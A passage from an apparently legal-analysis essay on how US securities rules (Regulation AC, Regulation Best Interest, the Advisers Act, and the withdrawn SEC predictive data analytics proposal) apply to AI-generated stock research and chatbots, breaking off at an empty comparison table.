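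The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Analyst Issued Stock Rating Inconsistent With Personal View* (2016) describes a similar case under Regulation AC. Charles Grom, who covered the discount retailer Big Lots, became worried in March 2012 after its executives made cautious comments. He talked to several hedge funds, four of which then sold all their Big Lots shares. The next day he published a report that repeated his "buy" rating and certified that it reflected his personal views. Within hours he told colleagues on an internal call that it was "not kosher to downgrade" just after hosting the company's executives. He later said he had been trying to maintain his relationship with them.

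The SEC charged Grom with violating Regulation AC. Without admitting or denying the findings, he agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a one-year suspension from the industry.

His employer settled eight months later for $9.5m. That figure is a poor guide to the penalty for a false rating, because the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Failed to Properly Safeguard Research Information* (2016) is mostly about the firm's weak controls over unpublished research. Analysts could share changes in their estimates and short-term trade ideas with favoured clients and the firm's own traders on morning calls and at "idea dinners". The order also covered the false Big Lots certification and the firm's failure to preserve some internal chats.

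The SEC could prove its case against Grom because he told colleagues what he really thought. A chatbot log might similarly show that another analyst was insincere, but Grom's case doesn't help the SEC against someone who sincerely believed a wrong number.

### Models that went wrong

The SEC has also punished investment advisers over faulty software. These advisers used quantitative models to manage clients' money, and their cases are closer to AI-generated research.

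An error in the code of AXA Rosenberg's model disabled a key component for managing risk. According to the SEC (2011), the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, learned of the error in June 2009, told others to keep quiet about it and didn't have it fixed immediately. In October he told the board that the model had no significant errors. The firm told SEC staff about the error in March 2010, after learning that an examination was coming, and told clients in April. The error cost clients $217m.

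Three AXA Rosenberg entities agreed in February 2011 to repay the $217m, pay a $25m penalty and hire an independent consultant, according to the Securities Enforcement Empirical Database's *AXA Rosenberg Group LLC*. Rosenberg himself paid $2.5m and accepted a lifetime bar. The SEC found that he violated sections 206(1) and 206(2), which cover deliberate and negligent fraud respectively.

The original mistake was innocent, and the SEC objected mainly to its concealment. But in its order, the SEC also criticised how the adviser had built the model. The law firm Cadwalader points out that the adviser had run simulations and tested the model but hadn't arranged independent quality control of the programmers' code. The SEC found that the adviser had violated the rule requiring adequate compliance procedures. This suggests that a firm can't rely on a model's generally sensible output as proof that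 its controls are adequate.

The SEC (2025) charged two Two Sigma advisers with breaching their fiduciary duties and violating the Advisers Act's antifraud and compliance provisions. The charges didn't depend on a cover-up by the firm. Employees had identified weaknesses in some of its investment models by March 2019, but the SEC found that the firm didn't address them until August 2023. The firm also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The advisers paid $45m each and had already repaid $165m to the affected funds and accounts. The $90m total was also for separation agreements that could deter whistleblowers.

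In September 2025 the SEC brought a separate action against the employee, Jian Wu. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says he manipulated the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Prosecutors also indicted him for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) adds that when Two Sigma discovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the models' parameters again to hide it. These are allegations, but they show that authorities will pursue a person they believe tampered with a model. They could do the same to an employee who secretly changed a research prompt to increase his bonus.

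The SEC's case against Two Sigma is probably the best precedent for punishing a firm that knows its research model hallucinates and does nothing for years. The SEC only had to say that the firm had recognised a serious weakness and responded unreasonably, not that anyone had intended to harm clients. But a broker-dealer could distinguish the case because Two Sigma managed clients' money and owed them a fiduciary duty, whereas a broker-dealer that publishes research usually isn't its readers' adviser. Two Sigma also settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's theory. The SEC announced the case on 16 January 2025, days before its leadership changed.

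### False claims about using AI

The SEC's cases that mention AI by name have mostly concerned "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of the technology. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle SEC charges under the Advisers Act. Delphia had said that it used machine learning to analyse clients' spending and social media data when it chose investments, but it hadn't used the data that way. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

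Later cases involved companies outside investment management. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto Automation had misled investors about a product that took drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025) notes that the charges included section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence, and that the SEC imposed no penalty because of the company's cooperation, finances and remedial work. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42m by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were completing by hand.

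*The First Real Test*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's analysis of the Saniger case, observes that the SEC is applying familiar theories to these companies rather than writing new law. That description is reasonable, and it explains why these cases offer little guidance on hallucinations. A founder knows whether people are doing the work he attributes to software, so scienter is relatively easy to establish.

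Private suits have similarly targeted what companies told shareholders about their own technology. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) discusses fraud claims against Opendoor and Upstart, which allegedly overstated to investors how well their algorithms could adapt to changing conditions. Counts of "AI-related" cases need some care, because some of the complaints make no specific allegation about AI. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) removed seven cases for this reason from a Stanford list of 53 through the first half of 2025.

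None of these cases involved a research report written by a language model, but the AI-washing cases suggest one way the SEC could bring a fairly simple case over such a report. Suppose the broker-dealer advertises that its analysts verify every figure, while its managers know that analysts approve most of the model's drafts without opening a filing. The SEC could charge the firm over the verification claim, which the managers knew was false, without having to prove that anyone knew the manufacturer's margin was 11.4%.

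## When does AI-generated analysis fall outside the research rules?

Most of the duties described so far apply only when a broker-dealer distributes something that counts as a research report. An investor who wants to know whether the manufacturer's shares are cheap can also get much the same analysis from a broker's chatbot that writes a note for her alone, an investment adviser, a subscription website or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. All four could give her the same 14.2% margin and $68.16 target, but the duties that apply would be very different.

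### A broker's note for one customer

When the SEC adopted Regulation AC, it listed communications that generally aren't research reports even if they rate a company, including an analysis "prepared for a specific person" or for a group of fewer than 15. FINRA's rule for shares instead excludes "any communication distributed to fewer than 15 persons". Its rule for bonds is closer to the SEC's and excludes analysis prepared for fewer than 15 people, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *WilmerHale Discusses a Bold New Regulatory Landscape for Research* (2015).

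The difference matters if, for example, a model writes a note for one client and a salesman forwards it to twenty others. The firm can argue under the SEC's wording that it prepared the note for one person, but everyone who received it counts under the FINRA rule for shares.

If a broker's chatbot writes a new note for each of 40,000 customers who ask about the manufacturer, then under a literal reading of the rules, each note is an analysis for one person and not a research report. An analyst therefore doesn't have to certify the notes, and Rule 2241's requirements on reliable facts, ratings and conflicts don't apply.

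The SEC probably had something smaller in mind than a chatbot open to every customer. It chose fifteen partly because Congress then exempted advisers from registration if they had fewer than fifteen clients in a year and didn't hold themselves out to the public, an exemption Congress repealed in 2010. Still, the SEC expressly excluded an analysis for a specific person and set no limit on how many of these a firm may produce, so the literal reading is hard to dismiss.

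A regulator's best reply would be to look at what the notes have in common. If the software stores one valuation of the manufacturer and rewords it for each customer, the firm has arguably prepared a single analysis for all of them. If the model produces a new valuation for each customer, the exclusion fits better. But customers may then get different targets for the same shares on the same day, and it would be odd for that inconsistency to exempt the firm from the research rules.

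Errors in private notes are also harder to find, because each note has only one reader, while thousands of people may read a published note and one of them may know the manufacturer's real margin. Correcting a private note is harder too, because the firm must first work out which customers received the wrong figure.

FINRA's definition also excludes a notice of a changed rating or price target if the firm directs readers to its latest full report and that report carries current disclosures. A chatbot that only passes on such notices would be a safer design because the analysis would stay in a document that an analyst has certified.

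### What Regulation Best Interest adds

A note that isn't a research report is still a communication with a customer. FINRA's content standards and the fraud laws still apply to it, and the firm must supervise the chatbot. If the note recommends a trade to a retail customer, the firm must also comply with Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that took full effect in June 2020.

When a broker-dealer recommends a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer, the rule requires it to act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. A retail customer is a person who uses the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The firm must disclose important facts about its fees and conflicts, take reasonable care over the recommendation, and have policies for handling conflicts and procedures for complying with the rule as a whole.

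The duty of care has two relevant parts. First, the firm must use reasonable diligence to understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and must reasonably believe that the recommendation could suit at least some retail customers. Second, it must reasonably believe that the recommendation suits the particular customer, given factors such as her age, finances and goals. A firm whose chatbot recommended the manufacturer without any person or system checking the filing would struggle to meet the first requirement. Correcting the margin wouldn't necessarily satisfy the second, because even a cheap share can be a poor choice for someone who needs the money next spring.

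Unlike Regulation AC, the rule applies directly to the firm and doesn't depend on a human author. One provision, however, requires firms to mitigate conflicts that give an individual employee an incentive to put the firm's or their own interests ahead of the customer's. A prompt that tells the chatbot to favour prospective banking clients gives no employee such an incentive. The firm would still have to disclose or eliminate the conflict, and a biased prompt is hard to reconcile with the general duty to act in the customer's best interest.

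The outcome depends on whether the chatbot has made a recommendation. The SEC judges this on the facts, and a message is more likely to qualify if it is tailored to the customer and could reasonably prompt her to trade. An answer that sets out the manufacturer's margin and valuation could therefore fall outside both the research rules and the recommendation rules, because the firm prepared it for one person and it suggests no trade. That argument is weaker if the answer includes a target price 17.5% above the market price, which most customers would take as a reason to buy.

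A private note for a pension fund may be the least regulated analysis that a broker-dealer can produce. Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover recommendations to pension funds. FINRA's separate suitability rule does, but it doesn't require the firm to judge whether a trade suits a particular institution if the firm reasonably believes the institution can evaluate the risks independently and the institution has confirmed that it is doing so.

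### Investment advisers

An investment adviser with no ties to a broker-dealer can send the manufacturer note to 300 clients without a certification. FINRA's research rules don't apply to the adviser, and Regulation AC covers an adviser only if it is a "covered person", broadly an affiliate of a broker-dealer that isn't sufficiently separate from the broker-dealer.

The test for separateness is close to Regulation AC's test for third-party research, except that the two companies may share staff who can't influence the analysts or their reports. The SEC worried that without this test, broker-dealers would send research through their affiliates to avoid certifying it. Smaller advisers that only the states regulate are also outside the definition, unless they are broker-dealers too.

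Shared software could accidentally undo this separation. Suppose a financial group runs one research model for both its broker-dealer and its asset manager, and engineers employed by both companies write the standing prompts. Those engineers can influence the content of reports, so the asset manager may have become a covered person. If it has, any research report by one of its analysts that it gives to clients would need a certification.

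Advisers outside Regulation AC are fiduciaries, which broker-dealers publishing research usually aren't, so they owe their clients care and loyalty. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC wrote that this includes investigating an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The 14.2% margin is almost exactly that kind of information. The investigation need only be reasonable, so an adviser isn't automatically liable for every mistake, but it can't easily defend sending out a figure that nobody compared with the filing. Clients can't waive the federal duty, so a footnote warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't remove it.

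SEC-registered advisers must also adopt written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. If an adviser uses the note to attract new clients, the SEC's marketing rule may apply as well. The rule prohibits material statements of fact in advertisements unless the adviser reasonably believes it can substantiate them if the SEC asks.

The SEC hasn't written separate AI rules for advisers, but its staff are asking about the technology. Brian Daly, director of the SEC's investment management division, said in January 2026 that advisers could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but not to replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that by October the division's director was telling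 advisers not to wait for guidance. Examiners are asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026).

An adviser owes its fiduciary duty to its clients. A non-client who buys the shares after reading the same note on the adviser's website has to rely on the fraud laws.

### Publishers and *Lowe v. SEC*

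The Advisers Act defines an adviser to include anyone paid to issue reports on securities as part of a regular business. But it excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". An excluded publisher doesn't have to register and owes its readers no fiduciary duty under the Act.

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court interpreted the publisher exclusion. Christopher Lowe kept selling investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. The newsletters recommended particular stocks, and subscribers could call a hotline for current information. One newsletter was supposed to appear twice a month, but only eight issues came out in 15 months. The Court still held that Lowe was a publisher. It based its decision on the statute and didn't decide whether the First Amendment would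 have protected him anyway.

Wilson Sonsini's *Information—or Advice* draws three conditions from the ruling. The publication must give only impersonal advice, offer genuine and disinterested commentary, and circulate generally and regularly, not in response to episodic market activity. The Court reasoned that the Act addressed the dangers of personal relationships between advisers and clients, which don't arise when someone sells the same newsletter to anyone who wants it.

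These conditions don't depend on who or what wrote the text. A website that has a model draft the manufacturer note and posts it for all subscribers is a publisher, just as if a journalist had written it. The wrong margin probably doesn't change that, since a newspaper doesn't become an investment adviser by misprinting a number. The Court noted that nobody had suggested Lowe's newsletters contained false information, but it was distinguishing him from dishonest tipsters. A site that took payment from the manufacturer to praise its shares would be much more likely to lose the exclusion.

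Regulation AC has a similar exclusion for the press, but a broker-dealer can't use it to avoid certification, because the SEC requires an analyst to certify any report the firm gives to a newspaper for publication.

### Is a personalised answer still a publication?

*Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (Marrero, 2024), a decision of the federal court in Manhattan, concerns how much personalisation the exclusion allows. Seeking Alpha sells stock analysis to more than 200,000 subscribers, with computer-generated grades and ratings such as "Strong Buy". Subscribers can link their brokerage accounts and receive warnings about shares they own. Two subscribers sued to recover their fees, arguing that the company was an unregistered adviser and that its contracts were therefore void.

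Judge Victor Marrero dismissed the complaint but let the plaintiffs amend it. He wrote that the alerts merely let subscribers filter content that any other subscriber could see. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any rating or warning was "created specifically for Plaintiffs and delivered only to them". He also rejected the argument that a publication must keep to a fixed schedule, a requirement that would have excluded nearly every modern financial news service.

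The judge contrasted Seeking Alpha with Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that the SEC penalised in 2006. Weiss used questionnaires to help people choose a service and sent trading instructions to some subscribers' brokers for automatic execution. The SEC found that this gave Weiss effective discretion over those subscribers' trades. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* advises operators of auto-trading services, index providers and sellers of model portfolios to stay careful despite the ruling.

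If a subscriber asks a website's chatbot, "I'm 62 and half my savings are in this manufacturer, so should I sell?", the language model writes a new answer that nobody else will see, whereas a filter only selects from existing material. On Marrero's reasoning, the model's answer looks like advice rather than publication.

A question such as "Is the manufacturer cheap?" is harder to classify. The chatbot again writes new text for one reader, so the answer is individual in form. But it contains nothing about her, and another subscriber who asked would get much the same analysis. Such an answer is probably impersonal, because *Lowe* was concerned with relationships of trust rather than whether two readers saw identical words. It must still meet the condition of general circulation. A publisher could argue that it offers the whole service on the open market, as Seeking Alpha does, while a critic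 could reply that an answer sent to one person hasn't circulated.

The distinction is also hard to maintain, because the subscriber may mention her age and savings in her next message. To remain a publisher, a site would need a chatbot that detects such details and does not adapt its recommendation to them, or one that only retrieves articles already available to everyone.

Writing for one person can therefore take a broker-dealer's analysis out of the research rules, but it can bring a publisher under the Advisers Act.

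### Stock analysis from an AI company

General chatbots now come close to the personal end of this range. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI introduced tools that let ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States connect their bank, credit card and investment accounts, according to the Miami Herald's *ChatGPT adds financial tools to help you integrate accounts* (2026). More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money. Quartz (2026) reports that users can connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, including Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood. At launch, ChatGPT could read a user's holdings but could not move money or trade.

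OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from "building or offering AI tools" that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit automating high-stakes financial actions without human review. The previous, broader version from October 2025 prohibited the "provision" of such advice, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Users could still ask the chatbot for financial advice under that version.

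A broker-dealer that builds a customer chatbot on OpenAI's models has to take this policy seriously, because it may require a licensed person where FINRA's rules would let the firm review messages later. The policy doesn't settle OpenAI's own legal position, because it bans only advice "that requires a license", and whether a chatbot's stock analysis requires one is disputed.

Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users. Disclaimers may help a company in a private lawsuit, but whether it is an adviser under the statute depends on what it does, not on its disclaimers.

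The SEC has raised the question several times without answering it. In June 2022 it asked for comments on whether index providers, pricing services and sellers of model portfolios were acting as advisers. Stradley Ronon's *ChatGPT Is My Investment Adviser* notes that the request didn't mention AI but that the same questions apply to it. In February 2026 Daly imagined a fund company offering an AI agent that answers investors' questions about its funds. "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" he asked, according to Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026). He called such questions solvable but announced no rules. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that he also left open who would be responsible for inaccurate information.

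Daly was describing a tool offered by a regulated fund company, so even an answer wouldn't fully settle how the rules apply to OpenAI or Google. In June, House Democrats asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice from AI agents. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers".

### Should the AI company register?

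The statutory definition of an investment adviser covers any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. An AI company arguably fits this definition. The company is a legal person, though its model is not, and subscribers pay it. If it sells a feature that connects to brokerage accounts and comments on what is in them, it can hardly claim to give investment advice only rarely and by accident. Using software to give the advice doesn't exempt it either. Robo-advisers, which choose portfolios mostly by algorithm, already register, and SEC staff said in 2017 that they owe clients the same fiduciary duties as other advisers.

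Stradley Ronon raises several possible defences, including that a chatbot resembles calculating technology, which has in the past fallen outside the definition. This argument works for a calculator into which the user types a margin and a multiple, but it is weak when the model supplies both the 14.2% margin and the multiple of 12 times operating income, because those figures determine the result.

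The company could also rely on the publisher's exclusion and the First Amendment. These arguments are strongest for general answers and weakest for answers based on the user's own holdings. Seeking Alpha's customers also linked their accounts, but the court accepted that Seeking Alpha only selected from existing content. An AI company can fairly add that it has no authority over users' money, which the Supreme Court considered significant in *Lowe*. This helps but isn't decisive, because many ordinary advisers recommend trades that their clients place themselves.

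If every answer about a share created a fiduciary relationship, a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to investigate each investment they asked about. It might then refuse to discuss securities, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose a useful source of explanation.

Whether a product is exempt should depend on what it does. A chatbot that explains the manufacturer's accounts to anyone who asks is close to a reference book or a newspaper. A paid service that reads a user's portfolio and tells her to buy more of the manufacturer's shares does what advisers do, and the arguments for exempting it are weak. Much of what users ask will fall between the two, so a statement from the SEC would be useful.

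Even if the company were registered, an injured user couldn't sue it for damages under the Advisers Act. She could only cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover the fees, which is the remedy the Seeking Alpha plaintiffs sought under state law. If she bought 1,000 shares at $58 and they fell to the correct value of $54.72, she would lose $3,280 and recover at most her subscription fees. Registration would help mainly by letting the SEC inspect the company and punish careless advice.

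### The same margin by four routes

Assume that the 14.2% is an honest error, as in the original example, and that the answer recommends buying.

| Where the investor gets the note | Who is responsible | Main duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker-dealer's chatbot, writing only for her | The broker-dealer | Content standards, supervision and Regulation Best Interest | No analyst has to certify or check the note |
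| Her investment adviser | The adviser | Fiduciary duty to investigate reasonably | She can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act |
| A publisher's website | The publisher, but only in limited cases | Fraud law | An honest mistake usually has no federal remedy |
| A general AI company's chatbot | Unsettled | Fraud law, plus an adviser's duties if the company must register | The company's terms put much of the risk on her |

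The same model could have produced the figure in all four cases. If the investor's adviser asks ChatGPT for the margin and copies 14.2% into a letter recommending the shares, the adviser owes her a reasonable investigation of that number, even if OpenAI owes her nothing for supplying it.

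## Why did the SEC propose rules on predictive data analytics, and why were they withdrawn?

Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply when a broker's app steers a customer towards a share without recommending it. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered such cases. It concerned "predictive data analytics", software that finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions. Broker-dealers and investment advisers would have had to check whether the technology they used with investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors', and correct it if it did. The commissioners voted 3–2 to issue the proposal, according to Powell (2023). The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, before adopting a final version.

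### What worried the SEC

The proposal grew out of concern about trading apps. In August 2021, after that year's frenzy over GameStop shares, the SEC asked the public about features such as push notifications, leaderboards and on-screen celebrations when a customer trades. It received more than 2,300 comments. Some investors wrote that the apps had drawn them from long-term investing into frequent trading, which can profit a broker even when the customer loses money.

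The SEC's proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), explains how software can make this old conflict worse. A model can send the same biased suggestion to all of a firm's customers at once through a chatbot, phone alerts and an automated advice service, whereas a broker who prefers expensive funds has to persuade customers one at a time. The bias can be unintentional, because a model that keeps adjusting to its own results can magnify a small bias over time. The firm may not notice if it can't tell which data the model relied on.

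The SEC cited its 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab as an example of actual harm. The case concerned an automated advice service that Schwab advertised as having no fee. The SEC had alleged that the portfolios held preset amounts of cash because those amounts guaranteed revenue for a Schwab affiliate, even though holding that much cash could reduce clients' returns in a rising market. The example supports the SEC's concern but does not necessarily show that a new rule was needed, since the SEC had brought the case under existing law, over Schwab's alleged failure to disclose the conflict.

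### What firms would have had to do

The rule would have applied whenever a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". A covered technology was any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC's examples included large language models, a model that predicts share returns, and software that picks research reports for investors based on their browsing. The definition covered technology rented from a vendor, but not a web page that only showed a customer's balance or a chatbot that reset passwords.

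Investor interactions included giving investors information, soliciting business, and trading in accounts the firm managed. An interaction counted whether the investor used the software directly or an employee emailed them the results. For broker-dealers, the rule covered only retail investors, but for advisers it covered every client, including institutions, as well as investors in the funds they advised.

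Under the proposed rules, a conflict existed whenever a technology took any interest of the firm or its staff into account, however slightly. Firms would have had to check for conflicts before first using a technology, before any material change to it, and periodically afterwards. They would then have had to decide whether each conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors', which many conflicts would not. For example, an adviser's spreadsheet could have shown the performance fee the adviser would earn from an investment, as long as the client got an equally good result. If the spreadsheet rejected good investments because the fee was too small, the adviser would have had to address the conflict.

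Under the proposed rules, a firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put its own interest first, promptly after it discovered the conflict or reasonably should have. The only exception was for conflicts that existed solely because the firm wanted to open new accounts.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between eliminating and neutralising a conflict of interest. A broker-dealer's model ranks two funds, each expected to return 6% a year before fees. The firm's own fund charges 0.8% and a rival's charges 0.3%, so an investor would keep 5.2% from the firm's fund or 5.7% from the rival's. But the firm has set the model to add 0.7 points to the score of its own funds because it earns the fees on them. Its fund therefore scores 5.9, against 5.7 for the rival's, and ranks first. A customer who follows the ranking with $100,000 pays about $500 a year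 more in fees, and 10,000 such customers pay about $5m more.

The firm could find this problem by running the model with and without the bonus, which is called A/B testing. Deleting the bonus would eliminate the conflict. To neutralise it, the firm could keep the bonus but weight investors' costs heavily enough that the bonus never decided the result. Cutting the bonus to 0.2 points wouldn't be enough. The rival would come first, by 5.7 to 5.4, but the firm's fund would still rank above another rival that charged 0.7% and left investors with 5.3%.

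Firms would also have needed written procedures for each of these steps and an annual review of how well they worked, even if they had never found a conflict. Their records had to include:

- a list of the covered technologies they used with investors, with the dates on which they introduced or materially changed each one
- the methods and results of their tests
- the reasons for their decisions about conflicts, and what they did to fix them
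- each occasion on which they altered, overrode or disabled a technology.

Broker-dealers would have had to keep these records for six years. For a research note drafted by a model, the records would have helped show which version of the model the firm used, though the list didn't mention prompts.

### Why disclosure would not have been enough

Securities law often deals with a firm's conflict of interest by requiring the firm to tell investors about it. The SEC thought this could fail for technology that learns from each investor's behaviour and changes what it shows them. An accurate description might have to be long and technical and could soon be out of date. A warning may also do little good if the software exploits habits and impulses, since these can sway investors even when they know about the conflict.

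Hester Peirce, one of the two dissenting commissioners, found this the most troubling part of the proposal. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2023), she argued that the disclosure system rests on the premise that investors can think for themselves. She also asked why the SEC had singled out these technologies when earlier ones had also let firms expand rapidly.

Gary Gensler, the chairman at the time, later pointed out that brokers and advisers already can't rely on disclosure alone. Even after they disclose a conflict, they must act in the investor's best interest when they give advice or make a recommendation. The proposal was therefore less of a change from existing rules than Peirce suggested. She also overstated its reach when she wrote that a firm would have to eliminate or neutralise any conflict it found, since the duty applied only to conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of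 the investor's.

The fund example supports the SEC on this point. A notice that the firm "may earn more from its own funds" would be true, but a customer who read it wouldn't learn that the bonus had reversed the ranking. Peirce's argument is stronger for simple and stable conflicts, which a firm can describe in a sentence.

### A definition that reached spreadsheets

SIFMA's *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* reports that the SEC had received nearly 100 written submissions by the time comments closed in October 2023, mostly from institutions and industry groups strongly opposed to the rule. SIFMA was one of the opponents. Thirteen trade groups warned in a joint letter that the unclear definition of covered technology could act as a "de facto ban" on technology, Hilton reports in *Industry accuses SEC of 'outright hostile' regulatory approach to technology*.

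The proposal's text supported critics who said it was too broad. It gave a spreadsheet as an example of a covered technology, if a firm used it to work out how investors should divide their money between types of asset. Mark Uyeda, the other dissenter, argued that the wording could include a pocket calculator or even an abacus. In *Statement on the Proposals re*, Uyeda (2023) predicted that firms would spend countless hours documenting why such tools had no conflicts of interest.

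The SEC responded that simple tools would need only simple checks. That would have reduced the work, but a firm would still have had to evaluate each tool and keep a record of it. Many spreadsheets also pose little of the risk the SEC used to justify the rule, because they don't learn and anyone can read their formulas.

Firms using the most complex models would have had the most trouble complying with the proposal. The SEC acknowledged that a firm probably couldn't comply if it couldn't identify all the conflicts in a model whose workings it couldn't see. If a language model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may well include the firm's own advertisements, along with millions of other documents. Peirce asked how a firm could ever know it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands.

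The SEC suggested building in "explainability" features, which give reasons for a model's output. A language model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it produced that answer. Comparing the model's outputs with and without a particular instruction is more reliable, but a firm can do that only for an influence it has thought of and can remove. The SEC also asked whether it should exempt models trained on very large datasets, such as all books in English, if the firm had no reason to think the data favoured it. Such an exemption would have made the rule much more workable for language models.

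### Overlap with existing duties

Opponents also argued that the SEC was regulating the same conflicts twice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* called the proposal "entirely unworkable" and said it ignored the existing rules on recommendations to retail investors. The American Securities Association's *ASA Opposes Proposed Predictive Data Analytics Rulemaking* (2023) said the SEC was eviscerating Regulation Best Interest.

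The proposal would have left Regulation Best Interest in force and added to it, so "eviscerating" is too strong. But the two would have overlapped. A broker-dealer that used a model to recommend a fund would have had to analyse the same conflict under both, with separate tests and records for the new rules.

Supporters replied that the existing rules left a gap. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gensler argued that investors deserved protection from conflicted interactions even when a firm gave no advice or recommendation. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, answered the critics in a second letter to the SEC, arguing that a broker's software can produce what amount to recommendations and can draw investors into a series of trades that aren't in their interest. The *Comment letter of scholars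 of securities regulation, financial advice, and technology law* (2023) also backed the rule.

The gap was a good reason for a rule about broker-dealers' interactions that aren't recommendations, but not for new duties on recommendations or on advisers, whose fiduciary duty is broader. Uyeda similarly said that the SEC should have narrowed the proposal to the "perceived gap". The SEC had considered a similar alternative, which would have applied the rule only to broker-dealers' use of technology in interactions without a recommendation. It also asked whether to limit the rule to AI and predictive analytics, which would have excluded most spreadsheets, or to tools that investors use directly, which would have excluded a model that drafts research for an analyst to send.

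### Cost and legal authority

The SEC estimated that a firm with simple technology would spend 25 hours on compliance at first and 12.5 hours a year after that. For a firm with complex technology, it estimated 350 hours and then 175. Peirce found these numbers hard to reconcile with the procedures the SEC had described, and she expected small firms to give up useful software. In a joint letter, IRI (2023) and other trade groups called the economic analysis inadequate and urged the SEC to withdraw the proposal. Markets Media's *SEC Urged to Withdraw Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* summarises SIFMA's complaint that the rule would burden many uses of technology unrelated to the SEC's stated concerns.

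These groups represent firms that would have paid for compliance, but the low estimates do look doubtful. They allow a firm with 50 covered spreadsheets half an hour for each in the first year, including time to write the procedures. For a large bank with one heavily used model, however, 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks, is a modest amount of time to spend checking whether the model favours the bank.

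The SEC based its authority on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets it restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes". The American Securities Association denied that the SEC had the authority to adopt such a rule. Peirce asked whether the SEC could apply it to broker-dealers when they weren't making a recommendation. The words the SEC relied on don't mention recommendations, so the SEC had a reasonable argument that it could.

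The SEC's legal position on advisers weakened in June 2024, when a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down separate SEC rules for advisers to private funds. The court read the relevant section of Dodd-Frank as protecting retail customers, but the predictive analytics proposal relied on that section to cover advisers' institutional clients and fund investors. The proposal's broker-dealer provisions were less vulnerable to this reading because they covered only retail investors.

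### The withdrawal

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others from the same period. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), stated that the SEC did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would publish a new proposal if it later decided to act in one of these areas.

The SEC's announcement did little to explain why it withdrew the proposed rules. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* (2025) connects the withdrawals to the new chairman, Paul Atkins, who had promised to return rulemaking to "regular order" and consider how rules overlap and what they cost. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* points to the Trump administration's different priorities and to a January 2025 executive order that paused pending federal rules. By the time of the withdrawals, Gensler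 had left the SEC, while Peirce and Uyeda were still commissioners.

The SEC withdrew 14 proposals on the same day, which suggests that the change of leadership mattered more than any new finding about AI. The SEC didn't conclude that software with conflicts of interest was harmless, and existing duties on conflicts still apply. Its staff have since asked about AI in examinations and speeches. Daly, for example, raised the registration of AI agents.

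### How much AI-generated research would the rule have covered?

A language model that drafts a research note with a rating and a target price would almost certainly have been a covered technology under the proposed rule. The rule wouldn't have applied if a broker-dealer sent the note only to pension funds, because pension funds aren't retail investors. It would have applied if the firm posted the note for retail customers or had a chatbot write a separate version for each of them. An adviser would have been covered whether the note went to pension funds or retail customers. A newspaper or a general AI company would have been covered only if it was also a broker-dealer or had to register with the SEC as an adviser.

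Even when the rule applied, it covered only one kind of fault. The table compares the model that favours the firm's own funds with the model that misreads the manufacturer's margin. In both examples, retail customers receive the results and the broker-dealer has no stake in the manufacturer.

| | The model that favours the firm's funds | The model that misreads the margin |
|---|---|---|
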